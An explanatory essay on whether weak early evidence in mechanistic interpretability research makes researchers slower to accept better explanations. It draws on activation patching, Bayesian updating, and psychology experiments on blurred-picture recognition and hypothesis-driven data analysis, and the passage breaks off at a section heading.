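# Premature hypotheses from early noisy evidence in mechanistic interpretability research

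## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit turns the numbers it receives into a new number, its activation, and passes it on. Developers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training sets the strengths of the connections between units, so nobody wrote down the steps a trained language model follows to complete a sentence. Interpretability researchers try to work out those steps after training.

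Mechanistic interpretability researchers seldom start with good evidence. An explanation often begins with a few striking examples or a result in a small model, and better experiments may come months or years later. The question is whether holding the early explanation makes researchers slower to accept a better one. Psychologists have found a similar effect in vision: seeing a badly degraded picture first makes a clearer version harder to recognise. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment on interpretability researchers. The available evidence comes from neighbouring settings and from a record of claims that researchers later revised, which is easy to misread.

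### How an interpretability study proceeds

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. A part may be a single neuron, a direction in the activations (a weighted combination of many neurons), or an attention head, the component of a language model that moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents internally. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of many rarely active features. A circuit is a set of connected parts that researchers propose as the mechanism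 of one behaviour.

To describe a neuron or feature, a researcher usually starts by running the model on a large body of text, recording the activations, and pulling out the top-activating examples, which are the inputs that produce the strongest response. If the top twenty passages all come from legal contracts, the researcher might call it a "contract feature". For an attention head, the researcher looks at the attention pattern, meaning how much weight the head gives to each earlier token (a word or piece of a word). A proper hypothesis needs more than a name. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs AI agents that do this work that a good hypothesis specifies what the part computes, which tokens or positions it works on, and what it contributes to later parts of the network.

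Looking gives low-resolution evidence, meaning evidence too coarse, scarce or noisy to separate the explanations being considered. Top-activating examples show only a part's strongest responses, and researchers must infer the common theme themselves. Sharkey and colleagues point out that arbitrary directions in the activations also yield plausible themes, and that the examples show only what accompanies an activation, not what causes it. Attention patterns have a similar weakness. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats the right pattern as necessary but not sufficient for assigning a function to a head. Sometimes the pattern also fails to hold on a wider set of text. Earlier work had labelled one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a "previous-token head", but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026)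 reports that across 150 passages, the previous token got the head's highest attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still fit the narrow set of prompts it came from, but it was too broad as a description of the head. Top-activating examples and attention patterns help researchers form hunches, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) relays an older complaint by Leavitt and Morcos that these hunches often never become claims an experiment could contradict.

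A result from one small model is coarse in another way, because it may not hold elsewhere. Trott compared nine existing training runs at each of four Pythia model sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in their random starting points. Attention heads that attend to the previous token appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after about two billion tokens of training text. Their location in the network varied much more. A claim based on one run about when these heads form would therefore have held in the others, but one about their location might not have.

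Testing means interfering with the network. In ablation, the researcher removes or neutralises a part and sees what changes. In activation patching, the researcher copies internal values from one run into another to see which of them change the output. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Copy one component's activation from the Italy run into the France run, and see whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. The score for component *k*, in the form that Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, set out, is a simple difference:

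Δ(*k*) = F(run with *k* replaced) − F(same run left alone)

Here F is often the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a competing one. A large Δ is evidence that *k* matters to whatever differs between the two prompts. It doesn't show whether *k* matters to what they share, such as the requirement that the answer be a city. Lan and colleagues add that a different choice of F can change how the components rank.

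Patching is much better evidence than looking, but it too has a resolution limit, which Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) work out exactly for idealised cases in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. Suppose two components have outputs *a* and *b*, where *b* copies *a* and both are 0 on the ordinary prompt. One theory is that the model's output is *a* + *b*. A rival is that it is *a* + *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*). Patching the first component changes *b* along with *a*, so the extra term is zero. Patching the second leaves *a* at 0, so the term is zero again. Only an experiment that sets both at once, say *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, can tell the theories apart. For linear connections like this one, and theories built from terms up to the third degree, patching one component at a time misses 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of theories with two components and 71.4% with five. In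 185 runs on three trained language models, one-at-a-time patching never missed the interaction completely, but in 171 of them the interaction was over ten times more visible when both components were changed together. On a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, changing one head altered the next head's effect by a median of only 2.62%. The assumption behind one-at-a-time patching therefore held there, but confirming it required the extra experiment.

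A description is a hypothesis until it has been tested. Sharkey and colleagues say that treating hypotheses as conclusions is "regrettably" common in the field. This produces errors, but the errors alone don't show resistance to correction.

### A wrong guess, undecided evidence, and anchoring

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) describes a first hypothesis that was reasonable and well supported but wrong. Some methods are meant to find the attention heads responsible for social bias in a language model by scoring each head on answers labelled fair or unfair. Alam suspected that the scores really followed the length of the answers, since biased answers tend to be curt choices and fair ones wordy refusals to choose. In one model, the ranking of heads by bias correlated at −0.950 with a ranking built from length alone, and four further checks supported the hypothesis. Alam then tested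 the same 60 questions under four prompts, two of them newly written to draw out long or very short answers. With the prompt held fixed, the relation was inconsistent. It was strongly negative under one prompt and positive under another, and among the very short answers length explained 1% of the variation in the score. Alam dropped the hypothesis, which had caused no delay, and reported that two of four predictions made before the experiment had failed.

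The same experiment ran into underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Among the short answers, the label "unfair" and the mention of a social group coincided in 59 of 60 cases, partly because the labelling rule used group names. The heads might respond to either one, and observing more such answers could not settle which.

It is hard to say how common this is in general, but researchers can count cases in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then listed every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each of these had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates,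 and most of these explanations contradict one another. They concede that toy networks may exaggerate the problem, but ask anyone who expects it to vanish in large networks to show why.

Nobody can list all the circuits in a larger model, but researchers can vary the analysis and see whether the answer changes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, fixed a plan in advance and searched for the circuit behind a single behaviour of GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published software. Of the 7,561 combinations that returned an answer, 47.9% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and the rest in the middle. The circuits still agreed with each other more than random circuits of the same size did, so they were not arbitrary. This is only one model and one task, but a team that ran only the first reasonable combination could have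 placed the behaviour in either early or late layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the resulting error, in which researchers find *a* circuit that produces the behaviour and report it as *the* circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that when the evidence cannot single out one explanation, the chance of finding a spurious one that fits grows with the number and complexity of the hypotheses considered.

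Anchoring, in the sense that matters for interpretability, is a researcher's error of holding an explanation more firmly than the whole evidence supports because it came first. Psychologists use the word more broadly, for example for numerical estimates that drift towards an arbitrary starting figure. Someone who keeps an old explanation while the evidence is inconclusive is not anchored, and neither is someone who was wrong but has since changed their mind.

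### The difference in odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the distinction exact. In its odds form it reads:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose two explanations of a feature, A and B, start at odds of 1:1. A set of top-activating examples is three times as likely if A is true, which moves the odds to 3:1, or a 75% probability for A. A researcher who backs A at this point will be wrong one time in four without having made any mistake. A patching experiment then gives a result that is twenty times as likely if B is true. The odds become 3:20, and the probability of A should fall to about 13%. Because the rule multiplies the odds by each ratio, the order of the evidence does not change the final odds, provided the second ratio allows for any overlap between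 the two pieces of evidence. If the patching result had come first, A would have dropped to 5% and then risen to 13%.

Underdetermination corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1:1, which leaves the odds unchanged. With anchoring, by contrast, a researcher attached to A reads the patching experiment as favouring B by only 2:1, arrives at odds of 3:2 in favour of A, and so still gives A a probability of 60%.

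Scientists do fall short of the rule. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, asked 1,096 psychologists how probable it was that certain published effects were more than trivially small, then showed them the results of large repeat studies a year or more later. Where the new results counted against an effect, average confidence fell from 63% to 28%, whereas a Bayesian calculation from each person's own starting belief gave about 5%. That calculation takes the repeat study at face value, and readers who doubt its quality or think the circumstances differed have good reason to update less. But such doubts do not explain the whole gap, because even among people who rated the repeat study highest for quality and similarity, confidence was still 17%, compared with a calculated 4%. The shortfall may come from seeing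 the original study first, but every participant saw the studies in that order, so it could equally reflect a general caution about any new result.

### What it would take to show anchoring

The 60% in the example has more than one possible cause. A researcher who always overrates top-activating examples, counting them as 30:1 when they deserve 3:1, would also reach 60% (30:20) after giving the patching experiment its full weight. Only changing the order of the evidence would distinguish this cause from the one in the example.

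| Researcher | Final probability of A: examples first, then patching | Final probability of A: patching first, then examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs both correctly | 13% | 13% |
| Always overrates examples | 60% | 60% |
| Discounts whatever comes second | 60% | between 5% and 13% |

A direct test therefore needs to compare people who saw the early evidence before the better evidence with people who did not. Some of the second group could see the same material in reverse order. Others could see only the patching experiment, and they should end at 5%. If the first group ends at 13%, that gap is not a sign of bias, because the examples carried some information and the first group was right to use it. Any gap beyond that is anchoring. The comparison is simpler if the early evidence is worthless, because both groups should then reach the same estimate.

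Researchers have run order tests of this type on users of AI tools. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had 110 students check kitchen rules against cooking videos with the help of an AI search tool. All the students checked the same rules, but some began with those the tool handled well and others with those it handled badly. Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it on the things it did well. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues recruited 713 people online to correct the boxes that a supposed AI model had drawn around blurred faces, and varied whether the model improved or got worse during the task. Order had only small and inconsistent effects. First impressions can matter, but how much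 depends on the task, and neither task is much like a specialist's task of weighing two accounts of a circuit.

A published correction shows that a claim was wrong or too broad, and perhaps that its authors now agree, but not what they would have believed if they had seen the later experiment first. A two-year delay might be due to stubbornness, the lack of a necessary tool, or flaws in the first attempt at a refutation. Even a prompt retraction doesn't show how many colleagues kept using the old explanation.

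Four questions get as much as possible out of such a record:

1. What was the early evidence? A handful of examples and a patching experiment deserve different odds.
2. What did the researchers conclude, and how firmly? A paper that offers a guess as a guess has less to take back.
3. What later evidence came, and could it separate the explanations? If it could not, holding on to the first one was no failure.
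4. Who changed their view, and how fast? The clock starts when the deciding evidence became available, which may be long after the original claim.

The fourth question is usually the hardest to answer, because papers record findings far more often than changes of mind. The evidence on it also comes closest to the missing comparison. If newcomers accepted a decisive experiment at once and the original proponents, given the same data, did not, anchoring becomes a serious possibility, though concern for reputation or honest doubt about the method would produce much the same behavior.

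## Recognising a picture that starts out blurred

Psychologists have compared people who saw poor early evidence with people who did not, using pictures. Interpretability research lacks such a comparison. In *Interference in Visual Recognition* (1964), Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter brought blurred slides slowly into focus. The worse the blur at the start, the less likely people were to recognise the picture at the end. Psychologists call this effect perceptual interference and have proposed three causes for it. A remedy that works for one cause may not work for another.

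### Bruner and Potter's slides

Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe Bruner and Potter's procedure in *Object Recognition's Garden Path*. Participants sat in two semicircular rows, on average 3.5 metres from a screen, and watched eight colour slides. Each slide started at one of three degrees of blur and grew sharper over 13, 35 or 122 seconds. In every condition the sharpening stopped at the same point, short of full focus, which Bruner and Potter chose so that most people would still fail to recognise the picture. Participants then reported what they saw.

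Everyone therefore judged the same final image, and only what they had seen before it differed. Those who started from a heavier blur recognised it less often. The effect was large. Rohrlich and colleagues give an η² of .78, which means that the experimental conditions accounted for 78% of the variation in recognition.

A heavy blur shows almost nothing that a lighter blur of the same picture doesn't also show, so this is the simple case where the early evidence is worthless and every group should do equally well. The final image was itself hard to recognise, so only the extra failures among people who started from a heavier blur count as interference.

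*Object identification in preschool children and adults* (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005) summarises another experiment by Bruner and Potter, which tested the effect of order. Some people watched pictures sharpen from extreme to moderate blur, and others watched the same range in reverse. Those who watched the pictures sharpen did far worse. This is weaker evidence of harm than the first experiment, because the gap also reflects the benefit of starting with a clearer picture. Someone who recognises a picture at its clearest can remember the answer as it blurs.

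Galloway (1946) and Wyatt and Campbell (1951) had already found the delay with projected pictures that sharpened in steps. Wyatt and Campbell showed each step for five seconds and then gave people 25 seconds to describe it in writing, whereas Bruner and Potter asked for an answer only at the end. The delay appeared under both procedures, so it does not depend on making people commit to an answer along the way.

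The effect of viewing time is less clear. Heuer (1999) described the experiment in the chapter *Perception* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, written for CIA analysts, and reported that longer exposure to a blurred picture made recognition harder. Snodgrass (1993), in *Facilitation and Interference in Identification of Pictures and Words*, attributes the opposite result to Bruner and Potter, with more time making recognition easier. Experiments that Snodgrass ran with Chun Luo, using incomplete pictures, suggest how both could be partly right. More time on the early, degraded versions increased interference, while more time on the final version reduced it. Slowing the sequence in Bruner and Potter's experiment lengthened both the early and late views, so it cannot show that spending longer on poor evidence does the harm.

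### A wrong guess that lasts too long

Bruner and Potter thought that viewers form a guess despite the blur and keep it because, as the picture gradually sharpens, nothing obviously contradicts the guess for a while. This explanation is the closest to the worry about researchers, since the viewer holds a definite hypothesis and gives it up too late, but it also has the most evidence against it.

Snodgrass and Hirshman (1991) tested it with pictures that had pieces missing. In one condition, people saw three very incomplete versions before the target, and in the other they saw only the target. The early versions made recognition worse, as expected. Snodgrass and Hirshman then made people guess at every step and told some of them whether each guess was right. This feedback did not significantly reduce the interference, even though being told a guess is wrong ought to free someone from it.

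Rohrlich and colleagues tested the effect of guessing in another way. In their first experiment, 40 students worked through 30 blurred line drawings and could leave an answer blank. The chance of a correct response was .44 after a wrong answer and .43 after a blank. If holding a guess did the damage, students should have done better after a blank. But a blank does not prove that a student had no guess in mind, and the blanks were not randomly assigned. Students probably left more blanks on the drawings they found hardest, which would lower the figure for blanks and could hide some harm from guessing.

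### Rival candidates that stay active

Snodgrass and Hirshman proposed that an incomplete picture partly activates memories of many things that share its visible features. When the clearer version arrives, the wrong ones are still active, so the right one stands out less. In their account, this interference can happen even if the viewer never settled on a guess. A neural network model built on this idea reproduced the interference.

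If leftover activation causes the interference, a distraction should let it fade. Snodgrass and Hirshman had people add pairs of single-digit numbers between views, and Snodgrass reports that this eliminated the effect. In Schulkind (2000), a brief blank screen was enough to remove it. Luo and Snodgrass (1994) developed the idea into a "competitive activation" model, in which competing answers interfere only once they are active enough. The model fits their finding that, with incomplete words, interference appeared only when people could identify the target fairly often, usually more than half the time.

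All of these experiments used pictures or words with parts missing, and blur turns out to behave differently.

### A wrong grouping of the parts

Rohrlich and colleagues attribute the delay to how viewers first organise the picture. To name an object correctly, a viewer has to see which patches belong together, separate figure from background, and work out the angle and distance from which the picture was taken. A mistake in this organisation rules out the right answer and suggests a set of related wrong ones. In one of Davison's (1964) examples, a photograph showed a small black puppy with a dark shadow beneath it, and people who took the shadow for part of the body guessed a bull, a hog or a grand piano. In Rohrlich's first experiment, people often saw two suitcases, one behind the other, as a camera, and two cars as an insect. Someone who has merged two suitcases into one object can give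 up "camera" and still be no nearer to "suitcases", which would explain why being told they were wrong helped people so little.

On this account, blur should interfere more than other kinds of damage because it leaves smooth, coherent shapes that are easy to group wrongly. Missing pieces break up the outline, so no strong grouping forms. Rohrlich and colleagues ran seven experiments to test this. People saw each object in a series of images that began at one of several levels of damage and ended with the clearest version. Some series contained only the clearest version.

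| Pictures | People | Time per view | Recognised at first sight, from worst to clearest version | Did worse early versions interfere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred line drawings | 40 | up to 15 s | 26% to 79% | Yes |
| The same drawings, rendered in black squares | 30 | up to 15 s | 16% to 77% | Yes, but less than blur |
| Blurred drawings, with other pictures in between | 20 | up to 15 s | 15% to 83% | Yes |
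| Blurred pictures of simple or complex objects, alone or in groups | 24 | 3 s | 19% to 73% | Yes |
| Pictures with pieces missing | 24 | 3 s | 11% to 65% | No significant effect |
| Blurred pictures, shown very briefly | 20 | 0.1 s | 14% to 63% | Yes |
| The same, each followed by a scrambled image | 20 | 0.1 s | 13% to 43% | No significant effect |

In the first experiment, once someone had recognised an object, Rohrlich and colleagues counted it as recognised from then on, even in the six cases where the person later changed to a wrong answer. Counting only new recognitions at the clearest version would have made people who had seen earlier versions look worse than they were, because they had already named the easy objects.

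Blur interfered more than black squares did, and far more than missing pieces did in a direct comparison. The grouping explanation predicts this pattern, and the other two give no obvious reason for it. Rohrlich and colleagues mention another possible explanation. As a blur lifts, every part of the picture changes slightly, whereas missing pieces come back whole in a few places. People may find it easier to combine one view with the next when the new information is concentrated like this. The researchers suggest testing this by spreading the restored pieces evenly over the picture, a little at a time.

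In their third experiment, up to seven other pictures came between two views of the same object, a gap of up to 105 seconds at 15 seconds per picture. The interference persisted and was not significantly weaker after seven pictures than after one, which is hard to explain by leftover activation that fades during a simple sum. But people had to look up their last answer for an object before turning to its next version, which weakens this argument. Rereading "camera" could have revived the old guess, or the old candidates, after any length of time.

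Two more direct predictions of the grouping explanation failed. Pictures of several objects and pictures of complex objects should both invite grouping errors and so lengthen the delay. In the fourth experiment, pictures of several objects were harder to recognise and complex objects were easier, but neither changed the size of the interference. Only 11% of the wrong first answers got the number of objects wrong, so Rohrlich and colleagues conclude that their pictures did not produce the intended errors. They may well be right, but then nobody has yet shown that changing the number of grouping errors changes the delay.

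The last two experiments can also be interpreted in more than one way. Vision researchers show a scrambled image straight after a picture to interrupt signals from higher to lower areas of the visual system. Rohrlich and colleagues think these signals carry the wrong grouping from one view to the next. The interference vanished when they added the scrambled image, but they acknowledge that the difference between the two experiments was not itself significant. The scrambled image also cut recognition of the clearest version to 43%, which is below the level at which Luo and Snodgrass usually found interference with words, so the rival-candidates explanation could account for the result too.

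The case that a lingering explicit guess hinders recognition is weak. Wrong grouping better explains the difficulty when a picture is blurred, and competition between candidate interpretations better explains it when pieces are missing. Both could operate in the same viewer.

### Children, adults and known alternatives

Young children find it harder than adults to think of one thing in two ways, so they should show more interference if it depends on that flexibility. Bernstein and colleagues tested 16 children at each of the ages three, four and five, along with 16 adults, on 48 line drawings. Each drawing began either at the most degraded of 30 levels or at the 15th, and both sequences lasted 18 seconds. Every age group showed interference with all four kinds of degradation: blur, random dots, cropping and shrinking. The effect decreased with age for blur and cropping, but not for dots and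 shrinking. Flexibility may therefore play a part, but interference persists into adulthood.

In this experiment, three-year-olds voiced an average of 5.6 wrong guesses over the whole session and adults 6.1, although blur interfered more with the three-year-olds. The number of wrong guesses voiced therefore doesn't explain why blur affected them more. A blurred start delayed recognition but hardly ever prevented it. Adults eventually named 98.6% of the objects, because the pictures here kept sharpening until they were easy to recognise.

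In a second experiment, with 12 people in each age group, Bernstein and colleagues compared sharpening pictures with pictures that started clear and degraded. Children said they could still see a known object at levels of degradation where they failed to recognise objects that were sharpening. Adults did not, and several said they had tried to judge the picture as if they did not know what it showed. Deliberate correction seems to work when people know what they are correcting for, but a viewer with a wrong first impression lacks that knowledge.

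Brady and Oliva (2012), in *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception*, found a case where starting with a coarse view did no measurable harm. They used hybrid images, which combine the broad shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another, so they look like the detailed picture from nearby and the coarse one from far away. Eight observers first judged hybrids of two facial expressions while standing still at distances from half a metre to six metres, to find the point at which the two faces looked equally strong. They then walked towards or away from each hybrid and stopped when the two faces seemed balanced.

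When observers walked away, they kept seeing the detailed face for an extra 107 cm. When they approached, they stopped within about 11 cm of the point they had given when standing still, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. For another 18 observers, who sat still while the image grew or shrank on a monitor, the equivalent figures were 109 cm and 12 cm. With scenes instead of faces, the figures were 54 cm and 6 cm. Brady and Oliva consider this asymmetry sensible, because someone walking away is losing detail and benefits from remembering it, while someone approaching is gaining detail and should trust the new view.

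Bruner and Potter's viewers were also gaining detail, but they did not update as well. Brady and Oliva point out that their own observers could see both candidate pictures beside the hybrid, whereas viewers in the older studies did not know what the picture might be. Those viewers may have given their first hypothesis too much weight, or they may have weighed hypotheses properly but failed to think of the right one while another occupied them. Brady and Oliva think the second explanation is more likely, because people who could see both candidates adjusted so well. If so, the early view still hinders recognition by narrowing the search for alternatives, but viewers would weigh a better alternative properly if somebody suggested it.

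The experiment doesn't fully support this inference. Displaying the candidates also shows people how to group the parts, which could have prevented the errors that Rohrlich and colleagues describe. Saying which of two faces an image resembles is also easier than naming an unknown object. With 8 and 18 observers, the experiment could have missed a small carry-over on approach.

### From pictures to research

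In *Perception*, Heuer argues that if Bruner and Potter's result generalises to intelligence work, an analyst who follows a problem from its unclear beginnings is worse placed than a policymaker who first looks at it later. The evidence that it generalises is thin. In *Strategic Deception, Counterdeception*, Heuer mentions successfully repeating several laboratory experiments with analysts, but he describes them as small, informal classroom demonstrations and gives no results. Experienced analysts on the same courses broadly agreed that such processes affect their work, but their agreement does not test whether they do.

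Heuer also describes causes of delay unrelated to perception. An official review of American intelligence before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war found that analysts often hastily compared each day's reports with those of the day before and did not consider the accumulated evidence as a whole. The reports together could have been strong enough to overturn the existing view even if no single report was. Heuer adds that once an assessment is in writing, both the analyst and the organisation have an interest in maintaining it.

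The result is even harder to extend to interpretability research. Perceptual interference delays naming a picture by seconds, while a research group may defend a theory for months. A person looking at a slide has no published claim to protect, no colleague to raise objections and no way to get a sharper picture. Some of these differences should make researchers slower to change their minds and others quicker, so we can't estimate the size of the effect in research from its size in the laboratory. The experiments do show that poor early evidence can make people worse at using better evidence, even when they have nothing at stake in the answer.

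These results also give reason to doubt the most obvious remedy, which is to suspend judgement for as long as possible while new information comes in, as *Perception* advises. That should help if the problem is a stubborn guess, but telling people to doubt their guesses would not prevent an effect that arises without an explicit guess. The students who left blanks had, at least on paper, suspended judgement, and they did no better than those who wrote down a wrong answer. Showing people rival candidates looks more promising given Brady and Oliva's result, though somebody has to think of the right candidate first.

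The grouping explanation applies to interpretability only by analogy. Researchers divide a network into parts before they describe what any part does. If what they treat as one feature is really a mixture of two, every label for it will be wrong, and rejecting the labels one at a time will not reveal the mixture, just as giving up "camera" does not reveal two suitcases. Going back and dividing the network differently would be more useful than doubting the label.

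Snodgrass describes a remedy that should work whichever explanation is right, which is to wait for a clearer view. Someone who sees a half-familiar figure walking closer from several blocks away will usually start studying the face at once, but the experiments suggest looking away until the figure is within about a hundred feet. Interpretability researchers can seldom wait, because someone has to look at the early evidence to decide which experiments to run next, whereas in the laboratory the picture sharpens whatever the viewer thinks. A colleague who joins late could examine the clearer evidence without having seen the early evidence first. According to *Perception*, analysts who are new to a country sometimes notice what others have missed after ten years of working on it, but newcomers differ from veterans in many ways besides the order in which they saw the evidence.

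## Analysing data with a hypothesis already in hand

Unlike someone watching a blurred slide sharpen, researchers can choose what to look at next, and the hypothesis they hold influences the choice. They may miss the evidence for a better explanation because they are looking elsewhere, or they may see that evidence and dismiss it. Only dismissing it is anchoring, which means giving too little weight to evidence one has seen. A researcher who missed the evidence needs to look more widely, but that won't help one who has already seen it and explained it away.

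### The gorilla in the scatterplot

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students two files of invented data, one for men and one for women. The files supposedly held the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. Yanai and Lercher asked one group of students to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that the correlation was positive in men. They also asked this group whether it could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the dataset.

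Nine of the 14 students without hypotheses found the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 19 who had them. Yanai and Lercher report an odds ratio of 4.8 (P = 0.034) and say that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find it. That overstates the difference, because an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. The probabilities were 64% and 26%, so students without hypotheses were about 2.4 times as likely to find it.

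The evidence is also weaker than the P value suggests. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed the data in *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, and calculated that the results were 5.88 times as likely if hypotheses make students miss the gorilla as if they make no difference. Someone who started at even odds should end up about 85% confident in the effect. If the analysis also allows for hypotheses helping students find the gorilla, the ratio falls to about 3. A commenter on *"Day science" and "Night science" are the same thing*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, pointed out that if eight students without hypotheses had found the gorilla instead of nine, the P value would have been about 0.08. Wagenmakers and Gronau found the claim plausible and hoped that a larger experiment would settle it, but nobody appears to have published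 one.

The 33 students also included only those who got far enough to count. Among 44 students, those with hypotheses gave up early or never started more often than the others (odds ratio 2.15), though this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). If it was not, the remaining students in the two groups may have differed in persistence or interest as well as in their instructions.

Even if the effect is real, it may not come from having a hypothesis. Students could answer all three questions without plotting the data, and Yanai and Lercher found that those given the questions very often skipped the plot. These students also had more work to do, and a group given three routine calculations and no hypothesis might have missed the gorilla just as often. In any case, the experiment measures attention rather than attachment to a hypothesis. The students had no reason to believe the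 hypotheses they were testing, and the gorilla did not contradict any theory they had proposed.

Someone who draws the plot can still miss what is in it. In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) gave people a task that made them attend to the blue crosses in a series of scatterplots, in one of which the green circles formed a dinosaur. When each plot appeared for one second, 93% missed the dinosaur, and at two and a half seconds 61% still did. "Missed" may be slightly too strong for experiments of this kind, though not for a student who never drew the plot. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that people who say they noticed nothing unusual can still do better than chance when they have to pick the unexpected object's colour or location, because people tend to be cautious about saying they saw something.

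### Can anyone explore without a hypothesis?

*The data-hypothesis relationship* (Felin, Koenderink and colleagues, 2021) rejects the idea of a hypothesis-free group. They argue that choosing what to measure, or which statistical tool to use, already involves an expectation about what might matter, which they call a "proto-hypothesis". Yanai and Lercher replied that this definition turns every conscious thought into a hypothesis. They use "hypothesis" to mean an idea that someone sets out to test, not the background knowledge that everyone brings to a dataset. Their example came from the field of Denis Noble, one of their critics. Physiologists measuring currents in the heart found one so odd that they named it the "funny" current, and Noble later helped build an influential model of heart rhythm around their findings. The physiologists needed to know how normal currents behave to see that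 this one was odd, but they had not set out to test for it.

This part of the dispute is mostly about what the word "hypothesis" means. Both groups of students had expectations, but only one had particular claims to test, so the two groups can still be compared.

The objection about relevance matters more. Felin and colleagues say that a gorilla in health data is no more a discovery than a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. Yanai and Lercher answered that the gorilla only served to record who had plotted the data, and that plots reveal clusters, outliers and trends that reverse within subgroups. They could have added that real measurements do not form a waving gorilla, so anyone who saw it would know that the correlations they had been calculating were meaningless. But Felin and colleagues also point out that everybody recognises a gorilla, whereas a scientific discovery is not so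 obvious in a plot. The experiment therefore tests whether people look at their data, but not whether they can recognise a discovery there, which is harder.

Felin and colleagues also compare such experiments to a magician's misdirection. In one experiment they cite, 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed an inserted gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. Felin and colleagues presume that the radiologists would have found it if told to look for anything unusual. Yanai and Lercher's defence was that they wanted to study distraction. That is fair, but it leaves open whether the distraction does more harm than good, since radiologists who also look for anything unusual may find fewer nodules.

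Gelman instead objects to treating exploring ("night science", in Yanai and Lercher's terms) and testing ("day science") as separate activities. A result is unexpected only relative to what someone expected, so a detailed model of what to expect makes exploration more effective. A researcher who has worked out how strongly a "contract feature" should respond to leases, invoices and recipes will notice a strong response to a recipe. The students' hypotheses didn't help in this way, because none of them implied anything about what a plot should look like. The hypotheses' lack of detail was perhaps more of a problem than the fact that the students had them.

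### One plot, two readings

In a later experiment, reported in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) asked 171 computer science students what correlation they expected between wealth and happiness. They then showed all the students an invented scatterplot and asked whether the data suggested that wealth leads to happiness. Richer people were less happy across the whole plot but happier within each of four age groups, which were marked by colour. Yanai and Lercher consider "yes" the better answer, because age could explain the overall trend.

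Of the 119 students who had expected a positive correlation, 42 answered yes (35%), compared with 7 of the 52 who had expected a negative one (13%). This experiment tests how people interpret evidence in front of them, so it comes closer to showing anchoring than the gorilla experiment does, but it still falls short. The students brought their own expectations, and those who expected a positive correlation may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read graphs. Nobody showed them the age-group explanation to see whether they would reject it. And 77 of the 119 did not give the answer that matched their expectation, so the overall downward slope apparently influenced most of that group more than their expectation did.

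### Finding the laws of an artificial world

Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney wanted a task more like research, in which people form their own hypotheses and choose their own experiments. In their 1977 study, people watched particles move among shapes on a computer screen and proposed a law to explain the motion. They were then shown pairs of new screens and chose one from each pair. One screen in a pair would probably produce observations that agreed with their hypothesis, while the other would let them test an alternative. People tended to choose the first kind, so they were biased in which evidence they looked for. But those who did get a result that plainly contradicted their hypothesis used it to reject the hypothesis.

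The task in the 1978 follow-up was much harder. Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, in *When Falsification Fails*, describe a world of nine screens containing 27 objects of different shapes, sizes and brightness. Participants could fire a particle from any point in any direction and watch its path. Invisible boundaries around two-thirds of the objects deflected the particles. Half the participants were taught at length the value of trying to falsify their hypotheses and of testing several at once, but nearly everyone, instructed or not, looked for confirmation. According to Psychology Wiki's summary of what appears to be the same experiment, nobody worked out the laws, and people tended to keep hypotheses that results had contradicted.

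The few people who readily dropped a contradicted hypothesis did worse, finishing further from the laws than they had started. Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney suggested that people may be unable to find regularities without some theory, even an incorrect one. A theory can also fail a test and still be close to the truth. Someone who thinks that every object repels particles will get a contradictory result from an object with no boundary, but is right that objects matter and would lose that insight by starting again. In the 1978 experiment, people could see contradictory evidence and still keep their hypothesis, but in a task this hard, keeping it was not clearly a mistake.

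### Why people test what they expect to be true

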